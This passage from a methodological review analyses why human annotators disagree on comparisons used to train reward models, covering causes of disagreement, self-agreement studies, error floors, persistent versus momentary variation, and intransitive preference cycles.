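Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, trace disagreement to the material, the task and the annotators, and note that these interact. For instance, people from different backgrounds may read an ambiguous sentence differently. Zhang and colleagues identified ten specific causes of disagreement over language model responses by examining 100 contested pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded another 50 pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed on the causes.

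| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: one response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: both refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
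| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes of disagreement. A difference in length is the most common, at 38%, with a standard error of at least about 5 points because each dataset's sample has no more than 100 pairs. When a MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other 53. Annotators can also disagree when an underspecified task has two reasonable readings. When asked to pretend to be a database server, one model introduced itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt. Two of the refusal categories are common in MultiPref but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample, so the mix of causes depends on what people ask.

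Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator errors. Their coding only partly supports this, because it identifies plausible reasons for a disagreement without showing that those reasons influenced the annotators. For example, two responses almost always differ in length, so coders could cite length to explain nearly any disagreement. A stronger test would check whether large differences in length are more common among pairs that annotators disagree on than among pairs on which they all agree. Agreement between the coders was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6 on the full set of causes for each pair.

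Disagreement also depends on how researchers ask the question. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study also rated each response individually from 1 to 5, at a different time and in a different order. Overall agreement was similar in the two formats, but the students disagreed on different items. How much they disagreed on an item in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with how much they disagreed on it in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item, and that very few items are ambiguous in every format.

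With only two annotators per item, however, a low correlation is weak evidence. Suppose half of the items have a 10% chance of producing a disagreement and the other half a 50% chance, whatever the format. Each item's ambiguity would then be the same in both formats, but the correlation between one independent draw in each format would still be only 0.19. In the actual study, the same two students judged an item both times, so stable differences between them should have raised the correlation. The low correlation therefore suggests that many of their disagreements were not stable, though it doesn't show whether the format or the passage of time changed their answers.

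### Whether disagreement falls on close pairs

A common explanation is that people disagree when two items are about equally good. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the difference in quality strongly influences agreement, illustrating this with two comparisons from the Reddit summaries. In one, 22 votes split 11 to 11 between two similar summaries of a question about a road trip. In the other, all 22 votes went to the same summary of a post about dating a married man. The argument risks being circular if the votes are also used to measure quality.

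Stiennon and colleagues offer better evidence because they grouped comparisons by the source of the summaries. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two random samples from a single well-trained model. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest, which were between a sample from a weaker model and a human-written summary. The corresponding error floors are 22.6% to 35% for the hard comparisons and 11.3% to 20% for the easy ones. If the easy comparisons involve larger differences in quality, as seems likely, closeness in quality accounts for a good part of the disagreement.

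Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern in Anthropic's data. They sorted held-out comparisons by the difference between their model's scores for the two responses. When the model was trained only on helpfulness comparisons, its accuracy closely followed the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model, rising from 50% when the scores were equal towards 100% when they were far apart. Annotators therefore contradicted the model most often on pairs that it scored as close. Accuracy also fell when the researchers kept only pairs in which both responses had high scores. They suggest that good responses are harder to tell apart, that the training data contained fewer of them, and that two high-scoring responses have similar scores.

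Jha found that disagreement between experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref rose slightly as the difference in quality between the two models that wrote the responses increased, although it would be expected to fall if close pairs caused disagreement. He divided the comparisons into three groups by the size of that difference. The experts' majority answer differed from the crowdworkers' on 48.1% of comparisons between closely matched models, 50.3% in the middle group and 51.4% between the most unequal models.

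This result is weaker than it looks, because the gap between two models is a poor measure of the gap between two particular responses. A strong model and a weak one may answer an easy question equally well, and two samples from the same model may differ greatly. The six models in MultiPref also covered a narrow range, with only about 20 percentage points between the highest and lowest win rates. Finally, the flat pattern could partly reflect the tie-breaking rule. The experts disagreed on half of the items, and when two people disagree, their "majority" depends on that rule. The three rates average 49.9%, close to the 49.8% that one of Jha's rules gives for the whole dataset and well above the 44.9% that another gives.

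Zhang and colleagues give a better reason to doubt that closeness explains all disagreement. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, they found that one annotator thought response A was much better while another thought the same of B. A single-score model has to place such responses close together because their support is evenly balanced, yet neither annotator saw them as close. A predictor given the annotator's identity could do well on these pairs, unlike pairs on which everyone is indifferent.

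### Error to remove or information to keep

Taking a majority vote treats the minority's answers as mistakes. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that this is right for some tasks and wrong for others. If two people count how often the name Susan appears in a document and reach different totals, at least one has made a mistake. But people judge whether a text is sexist from their own experience and beliefs, so researchers should record and analyse their disagreement. Tasks such as labelling an ambiguous photograph fall in between. Kraus and Kroll add that annotators also make mistakes on subjective tasks, because of fatigue, inattention or unclear instructions, and they reject the view that every answer is equally valid.

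They also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. They repeat a story from an earlier methodological paper, in which researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by violence and worked hard to make their coders agree. The coders did agree, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result few viewers would accept.

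Some evidence suggests that disagreement is largely error. When the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study discussed comparisons with one another, their agreement rose to about 95%. People with settled, opposed tastes would not converge so easily, although discussion also puts pressure on the minority to give in. Taking the majority answer of three contractors raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This could be because random mistakes cancelled out, or because a consistent minority with different tastes was outvoted.

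Other evidence suggests that annotators differ in lasting ways. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the contractors they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the omitted group with 69.6%. If all contractors had shared the same preferences and differed only by chance, the two figures should have been about equal, unless the groups judged different kinds of prompts. The 2.8-point gap is small, but it probably understates individual differences, since each group mixes several people and the models were not given the annotators' identities.

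Treating dissent as error also affects what a reward model learns. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref, using either majority labels or every individual answer. On pairs where no annotator opposed the majority, the average probability a model gave to its preferred response was 79% with majority labels and 67% with individual answers. Neither version reliably separated contested pairs from uncontested ones. Stiennon and colleagues found that discarding uncertain answers or excluding less reliable workers did not improve accuracy. Gooding and Mansoor obtained their most accurate reward model by training on a mixture of high-agreement and low-agreement pairs.

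Annotators can agree and still be wrong. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links. A model can learn a shared mistake like this without penalty.

Held-out error depends less on whether a dissenting answer is legitimate than on whether it can be predicted. Xu and Jurgens distinguish systematic from random variation because a model can learn only the systematic kind. Mistakes can be systematic too. If an annotator always misreads the instructions, a model that has that person's past answers can predict their later ones. Separating the two kinds of variation requires the same annotator to judge the same pair more than once.

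### Why many datasets cannot show disagreement

Many comparison datasets have only one answer per pair, usually because of cost. Stiennon and colleagues generally collected a single answer so that contractors could cover more comparisons. They measured agreement on a shared pool that made up 10% to 20% of each contractor's work. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and language models, each conversation belongs to one participant, so Jha found no item that two people had judged. Anthropic's crowdworkers likewise chose between responses in their own conversations, and at one stage about 20 of them had supplied roughly 80% of the data. A model that predicts held-out answers well in such a dataset may have learned the tastes of a small group.

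In other cases the researchers collected several answers but published only a summary. The original release of HelpSteer2 contained combined scores without annotator identities and left out pairs with high disagreement. Jha therefore couldn't use it to compare groups of annotators. With the support of the dataset's creators, Zhang and colleagues later released the individual ratings, including those for the omitted pairs.

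Leaving out indecisive answers also hides disagreement. Bai and colleagues excluded comparisons for which the crowdworker chose the weakest available preference. Ma and colleagues started with 2,800 records from Music Arena, a public site where visitors compare generated music, and kept 1,340 after removing failed generations, ties and votes of "both bad". They reason that users differ in how large a difference they must notice before they pick a winner instead of a tie. Filtering makes the remaining votes easier to compare, but the agreement rate among them is weak evidence about the excluded pairs.

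With one answer per pair, a model's held-out error gives only an upper limit on disagreement. If a model is wrong on 30% of a large test set, the lowest error any model could achieve is at most 30%, and two annotators would disagree on at most 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, of pairs. The annotators might never disagree, in which case all of the error would come from the model.

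## Annotators who contradict their own earlier judgements

When an annotator disagrees with everyone else about a pair, researchers can check whether that view is settled with a repeat test, in which the annotator judges the pair again after a delay without seeing the earlier answer. The self-agreement rate, s, is the probability that the two answers match. It is close to 1 for someone with firm but unusual tastes and about 0.5 for someone who is undecided.

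Self-agreement limits how well a model can do even if it is tailored to each person. If an annotator picks A with personal probability r on each occasion, and the occasions are independent, the two answers match with probability r² + (1 − r)². This is the earlier formula for agreement between annotators with r in place of p, so the same bounds apply:

(1 − √(2s − 1))/2 ≤ error floor with identity ≤ 1 − s.

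The error floor with identity is the lowest error possible for a predictor that is given r, each annotator's probability of choosing A on each pair. It equals the average of min(r, 1 − r) over annotators and pairs.

### How often people change their answers

In October 2026, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reported a small test of whether people repeat their preferences between an AI assistant's replies. Participants compared two replies to each of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to notes about their lives and preferences and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again and preferred the same reply in 51 (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had first rated the preferred reply "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had rated it "slightly better".

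If all the pairs were equally uncertain, a self-agreement rate of 68% would mean that even a perfect model of each person would get 20% of their answers wrong. If some pairs were more uncertain than others, this minimum error rate could be as high as 32%.

These figures are very imprecise. If the 75 answers were independent, the standard error of the 68% would be 5.4 percentage points, and the lower bound could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 31%. The true uncertainty is larger because only ten people supplied all the answers. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance, although most people would expect a gap in that direction.

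The test also counted a change from a preference to "about the same" as a mismatch. Ties made up 18% of the answers in the study's main data. If ties were equally common on the second occasion, about 14 of the 24 mismatches would be changes to a tie rather than reversals. Self-agreement would then be about 84% on pairs where the annotator stated a preference both times, and the lower bound on the error would drop to about 9%.

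Neither annotators' agreement with themselves nor their agreement with each other sets a ceiling on a reward model's accuracy. The study's reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of the "much better" answers, and people repeated such answers 73.9% of the time. At that rate of self-agreement, a perfect model of each person could be right on up to 84.6% of answers.

Much larger datasets come from the annual campaigns of the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), which ranks translation systems by human judgement. In the 2014 campaign, described in *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2014), annotators saw a sentence, a human reference translation and the output of five anonymous systems, and ranked the five outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed. The organisers split each ranking into ten pairwise comparisons, which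 gave 328,830 in total, and measured how often annotators agreed with each other and with themselves.

The table gives agreement within and between annotators as Cohen's kappa. The 2010 figures come from Koehn (2010), in *WMT10 Shared Tasks*, and the rest from Bojar and colleagues. The 2013 figures are averages over eight translation directions. The last column divides the rate at which annotators contradicted themselves by the rate at which they contradicted each other. This ratio equals (1 − kappa within)/(1 − kappa between) if the correction for chance is the same for both, because the correction then cancels out.

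| Campaign and annotators | Kappa between annotators | Kappa within annotators | Disagreement within, as a share of disagreement between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, experts | 0.44 | 0.60 | 71% |
| 2010, non-experts | 0.16 | 0.31 | 83% |
| 2011 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 69% |
| 2012 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 89% |
| 2013, researchers | 0.40 | 0.56 | 74% |
| 2013, crowdworkers | 0.25 | 0.46 | 71% |
| 2014, researchers | 0.37 | 0.52 | 76% |

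In every campaign, annotators contradicted themselves at least two thirds as often as they contradicted each other. The 2010 non-experts repeated their own answer 54% of the time and matched another annotator 44% of the time, when chance alone would have produced about 33%. These raw rates treat a tie as a third answer, so they can't go into the floor formula.

The results for individual languages are less reliable. In the 2014 campaign, annotators of German-to-English translations had a kappa of 0.344 with themselves and 0.368 with each other. Annotators can't truly agree with others more than with themselves if answers are independent and both rates cover the same pairs, so this result must come from sampling error or from differences between the pairs.

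In a third source, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependants, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the patients sometimes swapping sides and the features in a different order. Of the 82 people recruited, 52 gave at least 300 answers and stayed in the analysis.

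Participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time in the three repeated scenarios where almost everyone agreed on which patient to choose, and 86% to 88% of the time in the three controversial ones. Across the six scenarios, 47 of the 52 participants changed their answer at least once. Boerstler and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their minds about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

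Boerstler and colleagues define "stability" as the share of a person's answers that match their usual choice. It can't fall below 50%, and it is higher than the self-agreement rate. Someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time gives the same answer on two randomly chosen occasions only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Stability is still convenient for estimating the lowest error possible when the predictor knows who is answering, because one minus the average stability is the error from always predicting each person's usual choice.

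### Persistent disagreement and momentary variation

With both agreement rates, it is possible to calculate how much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people. On a given pair, let r be one annotator's probability of picking A, and let p be the average of r over the pool. Two different annotators disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). One annotator's two answers disagree with probability 2r(1 − r), and the average of this over the pool is 2p − 2 × (average of r²). Subtracting gives

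disagreement between annotators − disagreement within annotators = 2 × (average of r² − p²),

which is twice the variance of r. Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance across annotators of the personal margin 2r − 1. Since doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four, τ is four times the variance of r, and the difference between the two disagreement rates is τ/2.

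If everyone has the same probability of picking A, τ is 0, and people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. If the pool splits evenly into two camps with fixed opposite views, τ is 1, different annotators disagree half the time, and nobody contradicts themselves. The equation holds for each pair, so it also holds for averages over many pairs if both rates cover the same pairs and the same pool of people.

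For example, suppose 70% of annotators pick A with probability 0.9 and the other 30% pick it with probability 0.1. The choice probability p is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66. A predictor that isn't given the annotator's type should always choose A, and will be wrong 34% of the time. Giving it the type reduces the error rate to 10%. Two different annotators disagree with probability 2 × 0.66 × 0.34, or 44.9%, and one annotator's two answers disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. The difference of 26.9 percentage points is τ/2, so τ is about 0.54. Stable differences therefore account for 60% of the disagreement between annotators, and momentary variation for 40%.

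Asking the same people to repeat the comparison would show where the disagreement behind A's 66% share comes from. If everyone picked A with probability 0.66 each time, people would contradict themselves on 44.9% of repeats, and the lowest possible error rate for predicting a choice, given the annotator's identity, would stay at 34%. That error rate would fall to zero if 66% of people always picked A and the rest always picked B, because nobody would contradict themselves.

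Even when disagreement is persistent, knowing the annotator lowers held-out error only if some people's usual choice differs from the pool's. If half of the annotators pick A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.6, then τ is 0.09, but the error floor is 25% with or without identity, because A is the best prediction for everyone. Knowing the annotator would still reduce log loss here, since a model could assign A a higher probability for the first group than for the second.

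The table uses the kidney study's results for the three controversial scenarios as a real example. The last column comes from the mean and standard deviation of participants' stability.

| Participants' split between the two patients | Error floor without identity | Error floor with identity | Disagreement between participants | Disagreement within participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% to 37% | 36.8% | 14.2% | 47% | 20% |
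| 53% to 47% | 47.1% | 13.6% | 50% | 19% |
| 72% to 28% | 28.1% | 12.1% | 40% | 17% |

In the second scenario, a model without the participant's identity would do little better than chance, but one given each person's usual choice would be right 86% of the time. The error floors that use identity are slightly too low, because each person's usual choice is calculated from the same 10 to 20 answers it is then used to predict. To reach these floors, a model would also have to be given or infer each person's usual choice in that particular scenario.

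Participants in the kidney study contradicted themselves about 40% as often as they contradicted each other, compared with 69% to 89% in the translation campaigns. Disagreement was therefore mostly persistent for kidneys and mostly momentary for translations. This difference is plausible because translation annotators all compare the outputs with the same reference, whereas kidney choices depend on moral priorities. But it may be exaggerated, because Boerstler and colleagues picked scenarios on which they expected people to disagree, and the translation figures include switches between a tie and a preference as contradictions.

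### Why people change their answers

The simplest explanation for inconsistent answers is that a person finds the two items almost equally good. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers, which gave each patient a priority score based on a weight for every patient feature. On the controversial scenarios, participants answered more consistently when the two patients' scores were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. The relationship also held in a regression that allowed for differences between participants.

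This test is slightly circular because the answers to the repeated scenarios were also used to fit the weights. If someone keeps changing their answer to a scenario, the fitted scores for its two patients will tend to move closer together. But 46 of the 60 choices in each session used randomly generated patients, so the circularity probably explains only part of the correlation.

Carelessness doesn't explain much of the instability in this study. If people changed their answers because they were rushing, slower answers should have been more stable, but stability was 92.1% among answers that took at least nine seconds, compared with 93.1% overall. On the controversial scenarios, answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer, averaging 11.4 to 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 to 10.0 seconds for the others. Accidental clicks were probably rare too, because participants had to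 confirm every choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

The researchers also considered whether people struggled to compare too many features at once. In one uncontroversial scenario, the patients differed in all five features, as they did in the controversial ones, yet stability was 99.0%. The number of differences alone therefore can't explain the changes.

The screening limits how far these results apply. Boerstler and colleagues recruited only people with approval ratings of at least 98% on the survey platform, and they discarded every session in which someone failed an attention check. Carelessness may matter more in less selective data. In the 2013 English-to-Czech translation campaign, crowdworkers' agreement with their own earlier judgements had a kappa of only 0.242, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.075. The corresponding figures for researchers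 were 0.547 and 0.408. Bojar and colleagues stopped using crowdworkers for the 2014 campaign.

An item's position on the screen can also affect an annotator's choice. An annotator who has no preference and always clicks the left-hand item will seem perfectly consistent if the layout stays the same when a pair is repeated, but will seem to choose at random if the researchers randomly swap the items. In the kidney study, the patients swapped sides on the screen, so any such habit counts as momentary variation. A model that received each item's position as an input could predict part of that variation.

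People may also apply different criteria on different days, for example giving more weight to waiting time in one session and to life expectancy in the next. To check for this, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session of each participant's answers and compared the models' predictions on all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. When they used random forests, which combine many decision trees, the predictions from two sessions by the same participant matched on an average of 79.6% of pairs.

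Some mismatch was inevitable, because one session has too few answers to determine a person's decision rule exactly. The researchers estimated how much by simulating a decision-maker that always followed the same five rules in the same order. Models trained on separate sessions of its answers matched 88.6% of the time. Real participants were therefore less consistent than a fixed rule, but the 9-point gap could have different causes. Their priorities could have changed from day to day, or they could have kept the same priorities and answered close cases at random.

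### Answers without a settled view

Sometimes an annotator has no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research dating back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly from one survey to the next. He concluded that many respondents answered without having a real opinion, which is known as a non-attitude. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. Such a preference is real at the time but may change when different considerations come to mind.

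Ghafouri and colleagues argue that datasets used to align language models contain many answers of both kinds. They examined PRISM, in which people rated language models' responses, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts are, both on a 100-point scale. They looked for pairs of very similar items that the same annotator had rated at least 15 points apart. They found 136 among 683 candidate pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 among 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

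In 44 of the PRISM cases, the annotator had rated the same response to the same prompt from the same model more than once. The researchers classified 57% of these as non-attitudes, such as one person's ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for a routine reply to "Hello". They classified another 32% as constructed preferences, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model. The annotator might have seen the answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Most of the remaining cases looked like mistakes in carrying out the task.

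These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the 44 cases include only repeated ratings that changed by at least 15 points. The classification also depends heavily on the content. The researchers treated all inconsistent ratings of generic messages as non-attitudes, on the grounds that a greeting gives no basis for a stable preference.

In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared each annotator's ratings of prompts they judged to have the same meaning. Of these paired ratings, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version. This comparison measures sensitivity to wording, which can be stable. An annotator who always reacts more strongly to the word "alarms" would still give consistent ratings if shown the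 same prompt twice.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent PluriHarms annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators also gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The researchers conclude that inconsistency doesn't simply average out, because less consistent annotators also tend to judge prompts more permissively.

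The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may partly explain the link between harsh ratings and consistency. Removing annotators at random would also change some close majorities, so the 18.6% matters only to the extent that it exceeds the share that random removal would change. Even a large excess wouldn't show that the new verdicts were better. The researchers say it is still unknown whether this kind of filtering improves reward models.

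Both datasets also consist of ratings, so their inconsistency rates do not measure how often annotators contradict their own comparisons. Someone who rates two responses 87 and 70 on Monday, then 54 and 40 on Friday, has changed both ratings a lot but still prefers the same response. Small changes in ratings can also reverse the order of two items with similar ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as the explanation for the inconsistent ratings, because the inconsistencies varied with the content and wording and also occurred among annotators who passed attention checks. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained very little of the variation between annotators, so researchers can't easily exclude inconsistent people in advance.

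When a comparison allows only two answers, a person without a preference still has to pick one. Saravanan and colleagues model this as a fair coin flip, so the person's r is one half. The repeat test then counts their answers as momentary variation, just as it would for someone who weighed both items carefully and found them equal. More repeats can't distinguish these two people. To learn how many people lack a definite preference, researchers would have to offer an option such as "no preference", though this wouldn't show why they lack one.

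### Remembered answers and lasting changes of mind

The equation for τ assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent draws with the same probability r, but they aren't independent if the annotator remembers the first answer. In the earlier example with two types of annotator, suppose people remember a third of their previous answers and repeat them. Disagreement within annotators falls from 18% to 12%, while disagreement between them stays at 44.9%. Researchers would then overestimate how firm people's views are, because the estimate of τ rises from 0.54 to 0.66 and the lower bound on the floor with identity drops from 10% to 6.4%.

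The risk is greatest when the repeats come close together or the items are memorable. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) had five experts score an AI assistant's answers to 35 questions, five of which were duplicates. On average, the experts gave a duplicate the same score 82% of the time, but some may have recognised the duplicates in such a short list. The kidney study made recognition harder by rearranging the patients and mixing the repeated scenarios with dozens of others, but some participants saw the same six scenarios 20 times.

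Real changes of mind cause the opposite problem. Suppose everyone has a definite view of every pair, but 10% of these views change permanently between two sessions. The self-agreement rate is 90%, so the formula puts the error floor for a model that knows each annotator's identity between 5.3% and 10%, as if people were unsure of their views. But a model that had their latest answers could predict the next ones perfectly, while one that had only the old answers would be wrong 10% of the time.

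Distinguishing a lasting change from wavering takes more than two answers per person. A participant who chooses one patient in the first five sessions and the other in the last five has a stability of 50%, the same as one who flips a coin each time. If each scenario appears twice per session, as in the larger kidney study, the first participant's two answers within a session always match, while the coin flipper's match only half the time. A mood that lasts a whole session would also make the answers within it match, but it would not keep them the same for five sessions in a row.

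The people who complete a repeat test may also be unrepresentative. Only 29 of the 82 recruits in the larger kidney study answered every question, and only ten of the participants in the assistant study took the second test. If these people are more conscientious than the rest, the self-agreement rate for the whole pool is lower than the measured rate.

The right delay between tests depends on what the model has to predict. If the held-out answers come from the same week as the training answers, a gap of a few days captures most of the relevant variation. If the model will be in use for a year, slower changes in what people want also matter, and a three-day test would miss most of them.

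## How intransitive judgements arise and how they are detected

A cycle occurs when A is chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. It can come from an annotator who sometimes changes their answers, from one who never does, or from a panel whose members are each perfectly consistent. A cycle in a dataset is therefore not enough to identify its cause. Psychologists have argued about how to find the cause for more than fifty years, mostly in studies of choices between gambles.

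### Slips

Suppose an annotator firmly ranks A above B and B above C, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time on every pair. Her three answers form a cycle if she gets the first two pairs right and A against C wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. They also form a cycle, in the other direction, if she gets the first two pairs wrong and A against C right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9%. She therefore produces a cycle in 9% of triples. For any slip rate e that is the same on all three pairs, the cycle rate is

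e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

This is highest at e = ½, where the annotator is guessing and 25% of triples are cyclic.

The same annotator would contradict herself on a share 2e(1 − e) of repeated pairs, so if slip rates are equal across pairs, the share of cyclic triples is half the share of reversals. People probably slip less often when comparing A with C, the two items furthest apart, which should make cycles rarer still. If the cycle rate is much higher than half the reversal rate, slips are unlikely to explain all the cycles.

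Most slips don't produce a cycle. At a slip rate of 10%, the annotator makes at least one mistake on 27% of triples, but her answers on two thirds of those triples still form a consistent ranking. For example, if the correct order is A, B, C and she errs only on A against B, her answers give the order B, A, C. Even pure guessing gives a consistent ranking of three items 75% of the time, so a low cycle rate is poor evidence that annotators were careful.

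Random errors can also make one direction of cycle far more common than the other, as with the 8.1% and 0.9% above. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, therefore rejects the inference, made by some researchers, that such an imbalance is a sign of a real intransitive preference.

### Consistent people, cyclic totals

Majority verdicts can form a cycle even when nobody has made a mistake or holds an inconsistent view, a paradox the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. For example, three people might rank three items A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of them then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

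A dataset can have the same problem without any voting. Suppose a large pool contains equal numbers of these three types, and researchers send each pair to a different random annotator. Each answer agrees with the majority cycle with probability 2/3, so the three answers form a cycle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or one third, which is more than guessing would produce. When each pair has a single answer and different people judged different pairs, a high cycle rate may therefore reflect only how the researchers assigned pairs to annotators.

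One person can also behave like this pool over time. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. Out of 30 offers of each pair, she chooses the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. Her choices look irrational in total, but she always picks the nearer place. She teaches beside the alumni centre on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and the coffee shop on Fridays, so her ranking is consistent on each day but differs between days. An annotator who cares most about accuracy on one day and tone on another could produce the same kind of cycle.

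### Cycles that belong to one person

A person can also have a cycle that neither slips nor changes of mind explain. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that some people choose between gambles in a way that produces one. Regenwetter and colleagues later used an updated version of his five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $28.00 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $26.60 |
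| c | 9 in 24 | $25.20 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $23.80 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $22.40 |

Participants saw the chances as sectors of a wheel, on which a difference of one twenty-fourth is hard to notice. Someone who treats such chances as equal will compare the prizes, and so prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But the difference in chances between a and e is obvious, so the same person may compare chances instead and choose e. This rule of comparing prizes unless the chances clearly differ is called a lexicographic semiorder, and it produces the same cycle every time, even when the person follows it carefully.

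An annotator might apply a similar rule to written responses, choosing the more accurate one when the difference in accuracy is plain and the better-written one otherwise. In a series of responses, each slightly less accurate but better written than the one before, she would prefer each response to its predecessor, but she would prefer the first to the last if the total difference in accuracy were plain.

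It is doubtful that people use Tversky's rule. If they did, an attribute with the same value in both gambles would not affect the choice between them. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) reports a test with two gambles, one paying $4.25 or $3.25 and the other paying $7.25 or $1.25. When both gave a 5% chance of the higher prize, 95% of people preferred the first gamble, but when both gave a 95% chance, only 7% did. Changing this shared probability reversed most people's choices. Birnbaum suggests that any real cycles among Tversky's gambles come from an illusion in which two slightly different wheels look identical.

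### Counting cyclic triples

For an annotator who has judged every pair in a set, the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a way to count cycles in 1940. It needs only the number of times each item won. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others. An item with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triples, because any two of the items it beat make up such a triple with it. Adding this over all items gives the number of consistent triples, and the rest are cyclic. With n items,

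cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of w(w − 1)/2.

The largest possible number of cyclic triples among n items is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence is one minus the observed number divided by this maximum. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 when the number of cyclic triples is at its maximum. The table shows an example with five items, which form ten triples, at most five of which can be cyclic.

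| Answers | Wins per item | Cyclic triples | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect ranking | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| The ranking with first and third reversed | 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| The ranking with first and last reversed | 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Every item wins twice | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 0.0 |
| Guessing, on average | varies | 2.5 | 0.5 |

When an annotator guesses, a quarter of triples are cyclic on average, so the coefficient stays above zero on average. Its mean is 3/(n + 1) if the number of items, n, is odd and 3/(n + 2) if it is even. A coefficient of 0.5 is therefore no better than guessing for five items but clearly better for 25.

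A single unexpected answer can also lower the score sharply if the two items are far apart in the ranking. Reversing two items k places apart creates k − 1 cycles, so reversing neighbours creates none. Someone who gives nine of the ten answers in line with a ranking, and reverses only the first and last items, scores 0.4, which is worse than the average guesser. Regenwetter and colleagues give an example with 102 items, where reversing two items two places apart produces one cycle and reversing the first and last produces 100, although each set of answers differs from a perfect ranking by only one reversal.

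The count therefore measures how inconsistent a set of answers is, but not how many answers would have to change to make the set consistent. It also can't distinguish mistakes from a stable cyclic preference, because both can produce the same record when an annotator judges each pair only once.

### Conditions on choice probabilities

With many answers per pair, researchers can estimate p(A, B), the probability that A wins against B, and check whether these probabilities are consistent with each other across pairs.

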